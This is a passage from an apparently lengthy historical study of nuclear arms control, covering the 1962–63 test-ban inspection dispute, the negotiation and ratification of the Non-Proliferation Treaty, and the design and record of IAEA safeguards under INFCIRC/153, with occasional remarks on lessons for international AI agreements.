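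That September, at the tenth Pugwash conference, in London, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested a way round the deadlock. The conference was large and formal, and an unlikely place for a breakthrough. Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*, reported that everyone who had also attended the small conference in Cambridge a month earlier thought that one much more useful.

The six scientists proposed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed black boxes, in the countries under suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists told its members in early 1963 that the stations would be unstaffed and placed in the main earthquake areas. Their recording equipment would be sealed, and there would be some form of international or opposing-side supervision of the equipment and data collection. Sealing and supervising the equipment addressed an objection that Western experts had raised in 1958,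 that a host could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires. The plan also removed the need for foreign staff to live at control posts, where the Soviet Union suspected they would spy.

In 1959 the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* had already recommended unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. Soviet scientists had now endorsed a similar idea, and in November the Soviet government officially proposed it. The government later named three possible sites and said foreigners could help install the equipment.

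However, the Soviet Union offered the boxes as a replacement for inspections, while the United States was willing to have them in addition to inspections. Khrushchev moved a little that winter, offering two or three inspections a year in letters to President Kennedy. Kennedy asked for eight to ten, and his government soon came down to seven.

| Date | What the West wanted in the Soviet Union each year | What the Soviet Union offered |
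|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | an inspection of every suspicious event | case-by-case decisions, with a veto |
| March 1961 | 20 inspections | 3 |
| August 1962 | an unstated number, below 12 to 20 | none |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

A War on the Rocks article that treats the episode as a warning for AI agreements points out that no technical expert had arrived at either three or seven inspections. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The difference still affected the chance of inspecting a secret test. By 1962 the Americans expected only 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union. Suppose there were twelve such earthquakes and one secret test in a year, and inspectors picked events at random. Three inspections would have about a 23 per cent chance of reaching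 the test, and seven about a 54 per cent chance. If there were three secret tests instead of one, the chance of reaching at least one would be about 52 per cent with three inspections and 88 per cent with seven.

Those odds are generous, because they assume that inspectors always find a test once they reach the right area, and smaller tests would be hidden among many more earthquakes. But the odds don't show what chance of detection would make a treaty safe. A one-in-two chance of exposure might well have deterred a Soviet leader from cheating.

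The gap remained mainly because of American domestic politics and Soviet fear of spying. A comprehensive ban needed the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, and Richards and Zavales think it would have fallen short even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections. The physicist Edward Teller told Republican congressmen in January 1963 that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to a halt in testing with no policing at all. Any further American concession on inspections would have lost Kennedy votes. Khrushchev had little reason to concede more for a treaty that the Senate might reject, and he saw each extra inspection as another chance for espionage. The governments had also not agreed on how inspectors would work once they arrived.

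### Ten days in Moscow

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time he did not insist that underground testing stop as well. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans tried once more for a comprehensive ban but dropped it after a few days, and the negotiators agreed a text by 25 July. The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force in October, less than three months after the negotiators agreed the text.

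The negotiators worked quickly because the United States and Britain had presented a draft partial ban in August 1962, and the final text was almost identical. The treaty had five short articles and no verification provisions. Each side would monitor the other with its own instruments, so nobody had to build an inspectorate or agree on what inspectors could see.

The armed forces also gave up little under the treaty. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Fallout decreased greatly, but the two superpowers went on developing new weapons much as before.

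Both sides proposed partial bans before they agreed on one in 1963. Eisenhower proposed a ban covering the atmosphere and the oceans in April 1959, and Khrushchev rejected it because the Americans could go on testing underground. In late 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a ban much like the final treaty, together with a halt to underground tests without international controls, and the West refused. In August 1962 the West presented its own draft, which the Soviet Union rejected. The experts who met in 1958 had already agreed that tests in the air and the sea were easy to detect. Much of the delay between 1959 and 1963 therefore came from governments holding out for something more, not from not knowing how to check the treaty they eventually signed.

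### What the Cuban Missile Crisis changed

Barth, like Richards and Zavales, credits the crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, with making both sides more willing to compromise. The timing fits, since the Soviet Union rejected the Western draft two months before the crisis and accepted nearly the same text nine months after it.

But other changes would have made a partial ban more attractive even without any crisis. Between September 1961 and December 1962 the nuclear powers exploded more megatons than in any other period of that length, so both sides had already run many of the atmospheric tests they wanted. Fallout levels had risen, and some scientists thought milk might become unsafe. The United States was also shifting its strategy from very large warheads to smaller ones, which were easier to test underground.

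The crisis also failed to produce a comprehensive ban. The two governments moved closer in the months after it, but could not agree on whether to allow three inspections or seven. The crisis probably explains a good deal about why the treaty came in 1963, but much less about its contents. The earlier talks supplied the draft, though diplomats could have written its five short articles in a few weeks without them. The talks may have mattered more because, after nearly five years, they had shown both leaders that neither would get a comprehensive ban on terms he could accept.

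### Did the scientists bring the treaty any closer?

The political scientist Emanuel Adler has made the best-known argument that they did. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), he argues that an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs about how the world works and what to do about it, played a key role in creating the idea of nuclear arms control. No leader had experienced a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories and models, which this community supplied. On this view, the experts mattered most before any particular negotiation, when they persuaded governments that limited agreements with an enemy could make sense.

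Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, studies the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), tracing how ideas crossed the Iron Curtain and relating them to who held power in Moscow. Kraft and colleagues call the book the only in-depth study to place the Soviet Pugwash group in international politics. They highlight its findings on two later agreements, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles.

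The black boxes are the clearest example from the test ban of an idea moving from an unofficial meeting into government policy. Six scientists proposed them in September 1962, and by November they were Soviet policy. Few such ideas can be traced so clearly. Pugwash has claimed influence elsewhere on weaker evidence. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1964) declared that there was "little doubt" it had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal of 1962. Its main evidence was that its members had been discussing similar ideas.

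Sceptics can reply that governments used scientists when it suited them. The Soviet Union had already refused inspections before it took up the boxes, and it used them as a reason to keep refusing. Rotblat says that both sides tried to use Pugwash. In 1960 the Soviet government wanted Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow, which Rotblat considered obvious propaganda. Alexander Topchiev, the leader of the Soviet group, presented the request. Rotblat got it turned down, and Topchiev took him aside afterwards to thank him for opposing it.

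Barth's record of the 1959 meeting shows that the scientists there divided exactly as their governments did, which seems to support the sceptics strongly. However, those scientists were official delegates with terms of reference, unlike the six who proposed the black boxes. Unofficial meetings may produce agreement across national lines because nobody has to defend a government's position. The difficulty comes afterwards, when each government decides what to do with the proposal.

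Historians may never settle how much such contacts mattered. Kraft and colleagues note that many relevant documents remain classified and informal influence is hard to trace. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may also have influenced policy directly.

The narrower claim that the contacts shortened the negotiations has little support here. The treaty contained no black boxes, control posts or inspections, so the scientists' most specific proposals saved the negotiators no time. The Conference of Experts got formal talks started quickly, but it also encouraged governments to pursue a comprehensive ban based on data from one explosion. This may have delayed the partial ban they could have had in 1959, though that is speculative, since Khrushchev might have rejected a partial ban then whatever the experts had said.

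The dispute helped seismology more than it helped the treaty. According to Barth, the US Department of Defense increased government funding for the field more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. But governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996.

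## 1958 to 1976: negotiating and ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Partial Test Ban did little to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons, since a government could stay out of it or test underground. Ireland had been asking the United Nations to address the spread of nuclear weapons since 1958. States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty nearly ten years later, in July 1968, and Japan, one of the countries most able to build a bomb, ratified it only in 1976. Much of the delay came from disputes over whether West Germany could share in NATO's nuclear weapons and who would inspect its reactors.

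### A resolution that everyone could accept

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, proposed his first resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons on 17 October 1958. According to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, NATO governments disliked it because the United States wanted to share nuclear weapons with its allies to reassure them after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. One resulting idea was the Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet that NATO would crew and operate. Aiken withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on one modest paragraph about the dangers of more nuclear powers. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions.

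The General Assembly passed fuller Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960, though the second asked only for temporary and voluntary restraint. President Kennedy's new administration was more willing to overrule its allies' objections, and in 1961 Aiken asked for a binding agreement under which nuclear powers would not relinquish control of their weapons to other states, and other states would not make or acquire any. The Assembly approved his proposal without objection on 4 December 1961.

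Ronan (1961), *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, is a confidential report in which the Irish delegate Seán Ronan described how he had arranged this. He moved the mention of inspection into the preamble to please the Soviet Union. He declined to co-sponsor a Swedish resolution that raised the question of countries hosting their allies' nuclear weapons. The French would have abstained in a vote, so he got them to agree that there would be no vote.

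The resolution thus passed unanimously partly because it left out what governments disagreed about. The United States could argue that a NATO fleet was compatible with it as long as the American president kept a veto over firing the missiles. The Soviet bloc's spokesman complained that the text did not cover moving nuclear weapons to other countries' territory. Aiken suggested in his speech, but not in the resolution, that experts from the nuclear powers start drafting a treaty at once. Ronan reported that the major powers preferred to discuss the matter in a new disarmament committee, alongside their much larger plans for general disarmament. India's delegate warned that some countries might build bombs in the meantime.

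The new committee was the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC), which also took up the test ban in 1962. It first received a draft treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons in August 1965, three years and eight months after the resolution. American and Soviet officials discussed the subject in the meantime. A Soviet paper, catalogued as *Undated, untitled memorandum on Soviet-US Negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1963), shows that Moscow's main aim was to keep West Germany from gaining control over nuclear weapons. The two sides had little to draft as long as Washington wanted to keep the option of the NATO fleet open.

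### Five years over a fleet that never sailed

The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight from neither. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired it jointly, and it decided by consensus. France refused to take its seat, and West Germany and Japan were not members, so some of the governments with the most at stake followed the talks from outside.

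The United States submitted its draft on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union followed on 24 September. The American draft left room for a NATO force, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The two countries remained deadlocked for another year.

*Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), by a member of the Soviet delegation, gives the fullest account of how the two sides resolved this dispute. Some of his dates are unreliable and he is generous to Soviet diplomacy, but he also draws on American documents. By the summer of 1966 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had come to support the treaty. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told him that no treaty was possible unless it barred transfers of nuclear weapons to groups of states as well as to single states. In September Rusk assured the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko,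 that the United States had never intended to hand control of its weapons to a mixed force.

A small working group then drafted a ban on transfers that mentioned military alliances. President Johnson rejected it at Camp David in early October because he thought it might split NATO. The negotiators spent the next two months looking for wording that would rule out the fleet without naming it. They settled on a promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said this forbade the fleet "without poking the Germans on the nose".

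Each side also left some points unchallenged. The Soviet Union did not contest NATO discussions of nuclear planning, or American warheads on allied soil under American control. The United States told its allies that a future federal European state could inherit British or French weapons. Soviet officials said this interpretation did not bind them, but they thought such a state so unlikely that they did not pursue the matter. A new West German government took office that December, and its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, told the American ambassador that his country did not want nuclear weapons.

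After failing to agree for nearly five years, the two sides settled Articles I and II, the treaty's central promises, in about ten weeks. The United States gave up an option it might never have used, and NATO never built the fleet.

### Who would inspect the reactors

The dispute over inspection took longer to settle. EURATOM, whose six members included West Germany, Italy and France, already had its own inspectors. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors as well, because some might be Soviet citizens and steal industrial secrets. The Soviet Union answered that EURATOM inspection meant America's allies inspecting themselves. It insisted on IAEA inspection, although it refused to admit inspectors to its own civil reactors.

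The American draft of 1965 tried to satisfy all sides by asking each party only to "cooperate in facilitating" the use of IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards, which was a very weak obligation. The first Soviet draft did not mention safeguards at all. Both governments moved towards compulsory inspection in 1966, and Congress influenced the American position, according to a declassified State Department history.

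In March 1967 the United States proposed a transition of up to three years, during which EURATOM would carry on while the IAEA worked out how to check EURATOM's system. If the two reached no agreement by then, the IAEA would take over. West Germany's coalition government rejected the proposal, although Brandt thought it acceptable. NATO's council discussed the subject repeatedly that spring without result.

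The eventual solution came from middle-ranking diplomats who had no authority to offer it. *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006) is the American negotiator George Bunn's account. He and a colleague met two Soviet delegates for informal talks and walks in the mountains near Geneva. In a cable car, one of the delegates, Timerbaev, suggested that states could conclude their safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". This would let EURATOM's members negotiate as a group without the treaty naming EURATOM. An official in Washington had already compared the arrangement to company accounting, with EURATOM keeping the books and the IAEA acting as outside auditor.

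Timerbaev says the Soviet delegation took the idea from a treaty that Latin American countries had just concluded to keep their region free of nuclear weapons. Bunn lists that treaty and Timerbaev's suggestion among five sources for his own draft. Their accounts divide the credit slightly differently but agree that each delegation, unable to depart from its instructions, reported the text to its own capital as the other side's draft. This nearly went wrong when Gromyko discussed the "Foster plan" with an American ambassador who knew it as the plan of Alexei Roshchin, Foster's Soviet counterpart.

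On 24 August 1967, before their capitals had approved any of this, the co-chairs submitted the rest of the treaty. They presented separate, identical drafts because the Soviet Union was not ready to put its name to an incomplete joint document. Article III contained only a short heading about international control.

West Germany kept resisting through the autumn. Two senior State Department officials suggested dropping compulsory inspection altogether, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the arms control agency and the Atomic Energy Commission all objected. In December Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, urging him to accept. The co-chairs submitted a complete text on 18 January 1968, fourteen months after they first exchanged proposals for the article.

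The wording that ended the dispute left most of the disputed questions for EURATOM and the IAEA to negotiate after the treaty was finished, including how often the IAEA could visit a EURATOM plant and what it could measure there.

### The bargain in the first six articles

In outline, the finished treaty works like this:

- Article I bars the five recognised nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, or helping other states to get them.
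- Article II bars every other party from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring them.
- Article III requires those other parties to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also forbids exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states unless the material is under safeguards.
- Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises cooperation in developing it.
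- Article V promises non-nuclear states any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours.
- Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

Under Article III, states that ratified early had to open talks with the IAEA on a safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreement had to be in force within eighteen months of the start of talks. The first parties therefore had until March 1972 at the latest to bring their agreements into force. States that joined later had to open talks by the day they joined. Several Western governments had wanted three years instead of eighteen months.

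Article VI has no such timetable, though it would have been even weaker without the non-nuclear states. In September 1967 the Mexican delegate Jorge Castañeda presented amendments that led to the article. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) traces the article to non-nuclear states' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The treaty grew from eight articles in the August 1967 draft to eleven in the January 1968 text. According to the ENDC record, one delegate noted with satisfaction that many of the changes came from committee members' proposals.

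Non-nuclear states also won some ways to press the nuclear powers later. The co-chairs had wanted a permanent treaty with a single review conference after five years. Sweden won the option of further conferences every five years. Italy, encouraged by West Germany, argued for a limited term, and Brandt suggested five years. The compromise was a conference after twenty-five years, which could extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods but could not simply let it lapse. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

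The nuclear powers did not concede every point. Brazil and India wanted non-nuclear states to be free to develop explosives for peaceful purposes, but nobody could show how such a device would differ from a bomb. Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, asked at what stage a country starts to manufacture a weapon, since research, enrichment plants and political decisions all come before the final assembly. The treaty does not specify the stage or define a nuclear weapon. The United States told its Senate that manufacture depended on purpose, so building parts useful only in a bomb would count, while enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under safeguards would not. Leaving these terms undefined avoided a potentially long argument, but it left countries free to come close to a bomb without breaking the treaty.

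The co-chairs also found a way around the committee's consensus rule. Brodie's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* records that Roshchin saw no hope of an ENDC endorsement without unanimity, but thought the co-chairs could simply report their text to the General Assembly, which they did in March 1968. The Assembly debated the treaty from 24 April, and the co-chairs made further changes to the preamble and to Articles IV and V. On 12 June the Assembly approved the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including Brazil, India and France. Brazil and India sat on the ENDC, so either could have blocked the text there.

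### Twenty months from signature to entry into force

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and more than sixty states signed that day. To enter into force, it had to be ratified by its three depositaries (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and forty other states. The Soviet Union had first suggested thirty-six, and Mexico had suggested sixty. According to Timerbaev, the superpowers insisted on a lower number than Mexico's because they did not want to delay the treaty.

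On the night of 20 August, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. The US Senate had been about to take up the treaty, but its leaders now tried to put off action until after the November elections. NZPA-Reuter's *Non-Proliferation Treaty: Invasion Unsettles Senators* reported that they feared falling short of the two-thirds majority the treaty needed. Richard Nixon, then running for president, also called for delay. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty on 17 September, but the full Senate did not vote that year.

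Nixon changed course once in office. On 5 February 1969 he asked the Senate to act promptly on the treaty, while repeating his condemnation of the invasion of Czechoslovakia (Nixon, 1969, *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification*). Time's *The Nonproliferation Treaty* attributed the change to his wish to ease the way for arms talks with Moscow. The Senate approved the treaty on 13 March 1969 by 83 votes to 15. The invasion thus seems to have delayed Senate approval by about six months.

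The treaty did not enter into force until 5 March 1970, almost a year after the US Senate's vote. Timerbaev says the Soviet Union was waiting for the Senate, but that cannot explain the eight months between the vote and Soviet ratification on 24 November 1969. He also reports that Gromyko told the Soviet leadership that day that the treaty only had meaning if West Germany and similar industrial states took part, which suggests a better reason for the delay. The United States wanted to ratify together with the Soviet Union, and Nixon's government had decided not to press West Germany to sign.

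West Germany did not sign until 28 November 1969, the month after Brandt became chancellor and four days after the Soviet decision. The two superpowers deposited their ratifications together the following March. So even if the Senate had approved the treaty in September 1968, it might not have entered into force much sooner. But prompt American and Soviet ratification could have led West Germany to sign earlier. Gromyko noted that West German opponents of the treaty were citing the superpowers' slowness as a reason to wait.

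The treaty formally needed ratification by forty-three states to enter into force, but the Soviet Union had in effect added its own condition, that West Germany sign it.

### States still outside in 1970

The treaty had 46 parties when it entered into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Many of the countries best able to build a bomb had not yet joined.

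| State | Signed | Ratified or acceded | Time after entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 | 5 years |
| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 | 5 years |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years |
| China | did not sign | March 1992 | 22 years |
| France | did not sign | August 1992 | 22 years |

According to Bunn, West Germany and Italy ratified late because EURATOM's non-nuclear members were waiting for the IAEA to negotiate safeguards rules they could accept. Waiting gave them considerable leverage, because they could stay out of the treaty if they disliked the rules. It also broke no deadline, since the eighteen-month limit applied only to states that had ratified. Part of the argument that the negotiators had set aside in 1967 therefore delayed ratification. Bunn's recollection that all these countries signed on the first day is wrong about West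 Germany and Italy.

Japan objected during the negotiations to letting EURATOM inspect itself, and it wanted terms as favourable as EURATOM's before it ratified. It also told the General Assembly that the treaty would lack a moral basis if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament.

China called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join. France also refused to sign, but promised to behave as if it had. Both joined in 1992 by accession, the procedure for states that have not signed a treaty. They count as nuclear powers under the treaty because each had exploded a bomb before 1 January 1967, but it could enter into force without them. If all five nuclear powers had been required to ratify, the treaty could not have entered into force until August 1992.

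India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. South Sudan, independent since 2011, is the only other state that has not joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, though the withdrawal's legality is disputed.

A secret American study of February 1963 named eight countries likely to be able to produce nuclear weapons within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. By June 1976 five of them had joined the treaty as non-nuclear states. Of the three that had not, China had an arsenal, Israel had secretly become able to build a bomb in about 1967, and India had exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The treaty only partly explains why the other five did not build a bomb, since some had little wish for one by the time they ratified. Still, West Germany, Italy and Japan ratified slowly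 without building arsenals, while India and Israel, which had stronger reasons to want a bomb, did not ratify at all.

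## 1970 to today: building the safeguards that the Non-Proliferation Treaty required

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970, its parties without nuclear weapons had promised to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but nobody had written the terms. The agency's existing rules, INFCIRC/66, applied only to particular plants and materials, whereas the new agreements had to cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. States that had already ratified the treaty had until about the start of March 1972 to bring their agreements into force.

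### Nine months of meetings

In early April 1970 the IAEA's Board created a committee, open to every member state, to work out what the safeguards agreements should contain. According to the IAEA's *ready for negotiation* (1971), the committee met 82 times between June 1970 and 10 March 1971, and nearly 50 states took part. The Board approved the last part of the committee's work on 20 April. The result was INFCIRC/153, which states still use as the model for what are now called comprehensive safeguards agreements.

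The delegates had disagreed at first. Ungerer (1971), in *safeguards*, a set of recollections by five of the negotiators, describes several camps. Many states that had ratified had hardly any nuclear industry and wanted to finish before the deadline. Others had large industries and would not ratify until they had seen acceptable terms. Those outside EURATOM also wanted to be treated as well as its members. States that had not signed the treaty mostly wanted to avoid paying for it.

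The committee could still work quickly because it had an existing system to adapt. IAEA inspectors had been visiting reactors since 1962, and the agency's staff prepared papers and answered technical questions throughout. The treaty had also settled the most divisive question, whether the IAEA would do the checking. The countries with the strongest objections also had something to gain from a deal. Ungerer, who represented West Germany, thought that failure would have made ratification harder, perhaps impossible, in a number of countries.

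The British delegate, Peter Kelly, recalled that people took their disputes from the boardroom to the lounge and nearby restaurants. He once received a draft apparently marked with the time its author had finished it, 8.10. The next morning he handed back a counter-draft timed at 6.35.

The five negotiators wrote for the agency's own magazine soon after they finished, and most were very pleased with their work. Ryukichi Imai, from the Japanese nuclear industry, was more critical. He wrote that delegates had not always understood the agreed text in the same way, partly because they ran short of time. They left a great deal to "subsidiary arrangements", the detailed procedures that each state and the agency would negotiate for individual plants.

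The Board also saved time by letting the agency start talks with states in July 1970, using unfinished versions of the model. It approved the first two agreements, with Finland and Austria, on 9 June 1971, seven weeks after it approved the full model. Negotiators of an AI agreement could not expect to match this speed without an existing agency to build on. The Board approved the model almost fourteen years after the IAEA was founded in 1957.

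### How inspectors check a country's accounts

Under INFCIRC/153, the state sets up a national system to account for its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the accounts. The state starts by sending the IAEA a report of all the material it has. After that, records, reports and inspectors' checks work much as they did under the 1961 rules. Accounting begins only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so a country that only mines uranium has almost nothing to account for.

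Each plant consists of one or more material balance areas, zones where the operator measures everything that goes in or out. Inspectors normally go only to agreed "strategic points", where material is easiest to measure or watch, which limits what they can learn about a company's methods. The model provides for three kinds of inspection:

- Ad hoc inspections check the initial report and material entering or leaving the country.
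- Routine inspections check the records and the strategic points.
- Special inspections are for unusual events, or for when the agency decides that it cannot do its job with what it has learned from the routine ones. They can go beyond the strategic points, but the state has to agree to the extra access.

Inspectors cannot be at every site all the time, so they leave seals and cameras in place. A seal on a container or a reactor lid shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera can record a pond of used fuel for months. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

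Safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material in time for other governments to react. A significant quantity is roughly what a country would need for one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so a skilled designer could build a bomb with less than the IAEA's figure.

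The timeliness goal is how quickly the agency aims to notice a diversion. It depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon. The basic goal is one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

### A fuel plant in numbers

Suppose a factory makes fuel for power reactors from uranium enriched to 4 per cent. It handles 400 tonnes a year, containing 16,000 kilograms of uranium-235. Once a year the operator stops work and measures everything on the premises while inspectors check.

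| Uranium-235 in the plant's accounts | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,200 |
| Received during the year | + 16,000 |
| Shipped during the year | − 15,900 |
| Stock there should be | 1,300 |
| Stock actually measured | 1,240 |
| Material unaccounted for | 60 |

The apparent 60-kilogram shortfall may come from errors in weighing and chemical analysis, and from uranium stuck to pipes. The IAEA expects a plant of this kind to account for its uranium with a standard error of about 0.3 per cent of throughput, which here is 48 kilograms. If errors follow a bell curve, a plant from which no uranium had been diverted would show a shortfall of 60 kilograms or more about one year in ten.

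The agency therefore has to choose how large a shortfall should trigger an investigation. If it accepts a false alarm one year in twenty, the threshold is 79 kilograms. A theft of exactly one significant quantity, 75 kilograms, would then trigger an investigation only about 47 per cent of the time. In a plant a quarter of the size, the standard error would be 12 kilograms and the same theft would almost certainly be detected. Bookkeeping is thus less likely to detect a theft of a given size in a larger plant. This is a serious problem at large plants that handle plutonium, where one significant quantity is only 8 kilograms.

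Inspectors also have to check that the stock is real. A finished fuel assembly, the bundle of rods that goes into a reactor, contains about 18 kilograms of uranium-235, so someone diverting fuel would need to take five. If five of the 200 assemblies in a store are dummies, inspectors who test 26 at random have about an even chance of finding at least one dummy, and they must test 74 to raise that chance to 90 per cent.

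The committee also limited how much time inspectors could spend at each site. For a plant like this one, the limit is 100 inspector-days a year, plus 0.4 of a day for each "effective kilogram", which is the weight of uranium multiplied by the square of its enrichment. This plant has 640 effective kilograms, so its limit is 356 days. The limit for a power reactor is 50 days, because its fuel arrives and leaves in whole assemblies that inspectors can count.

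### Who met the deadline

The dates in the third column are calculated as if states used all the time the treaty allowed. The first parties had until March 1972, and states that joined later had eighteen months from joining.

| State or group | Joined the treaty | Agreement due | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | February 1969 | March 1972 | February 1972 |
| Iraq | October 1969 | March 1972 | February 1972 |
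| Iran | February 1970 | March 1972 | May 1974 |
| West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries, through EURATOM | May 1975 | November 1976 | February 1977 |
| Japan | June 1976 | December 1977 | December 1977 |
| North Korea | December 1985 | June 1987 | April 1992 |
| Somalia | March 1970 | March 1972 | 2026 |

EURATOM's agreement was only about three months late by this measure, but the time the treaty allowed did not start until EURATOM's members ratified the treaty. Those members had transferred their powers over safeguards to the community, so, as Ungerer foresaw, the negotiators had to adapt the model agreement. They signed their version in April 1973, two years after the Board approved the model, and it took almost four more years to enter into force. The IAEA therefore had no comprehensive agreement with West Germany or Italy until nearly seven years after the treaty took effect.

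Japan, which had waited to see EURATOM's terms before ratifying, met its own deadline with about a week to spare.

Many of the remaining latecomers had little or nothing to inspect. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four non-nuclear states without a comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. South Sudan is not a party to the treaty. Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force in 2026, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That left Equatorial Guinea, which joined the treaty in 1984, as the only party without one in June 2026.

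North Korea is the important exception, because it was building a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium while it had no safeguards agreement. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples did not match what it had declared.

### From one employee to a few hundred inspectors

The safeguards division had one employee in July 1958. The agency had about 200 inspectors by the late 1980s and has somewhat under 300 now, so most of the growth came in the 1970s and 1980s, when the new agreements entered into force and countries built many more power reactors.

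Spending on safeguards also rose, from between one and two million dollars in 1970 to about 20 million in 1980 and over 50 million in 1990. These figures are rough, but they suggest a roughly tenfold rise in twenty years, even after inflation. From the mid-1980s until 2003, however, member states allowed no real growth in the agency's regular budget. Safeguards cost perhaps 70 to 80 million dollars in 2000, about 120 million euros in 2010 and about 150 million euros in the early 2020s.

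The agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, Xinhua reported. It depends on its members to pay their shares of its budget on time. nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a reposted opinion article, reports that the United States and China, which owe 45 per cent of the budget between them, have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon.

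### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq brought its safeguards agreement into force on time, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave IAEA teams much wider powers in Iraq. The teams found that Iraq had spent years on a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones inspectors had been visiting.

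The inspectors had checked what Iraq declared, which did not include the programme. INFCIRC/153 covered undeclared material too, because it required a state to put all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. In principle, the agency could have used a special inspection to look elsewhere. But it had little information on where to look, and in practice it concentrated on declared plants. Many of the governments that wrote INFCIRC/153 had wanted this focus. Imai wrote in 1971 that safeguards should not be "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder".

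Governments also had warnings before 1991. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981, people asked whether safeguards would have caught any military use of it in time, and Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors joined the debate. According to *INFCIRC 153 after 25 years* (1997), the US arms control agency had a detailed review of the model's negotiating history by 1984, but kept it classified until 1996. After the 1991 war, governments could no longer tolerate a weakness that was already known.

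### Two years that became four

The Board started with steps that needed no new treaty. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections. It also asked states to send the designs of new plants as soon as they decided to build them, rather than shortly before nuclear material arrived. A year later the agency tried to use a special inspection to resolve the discrepancies in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency could report the refusal to the Security Council but had no power to force an inspection.

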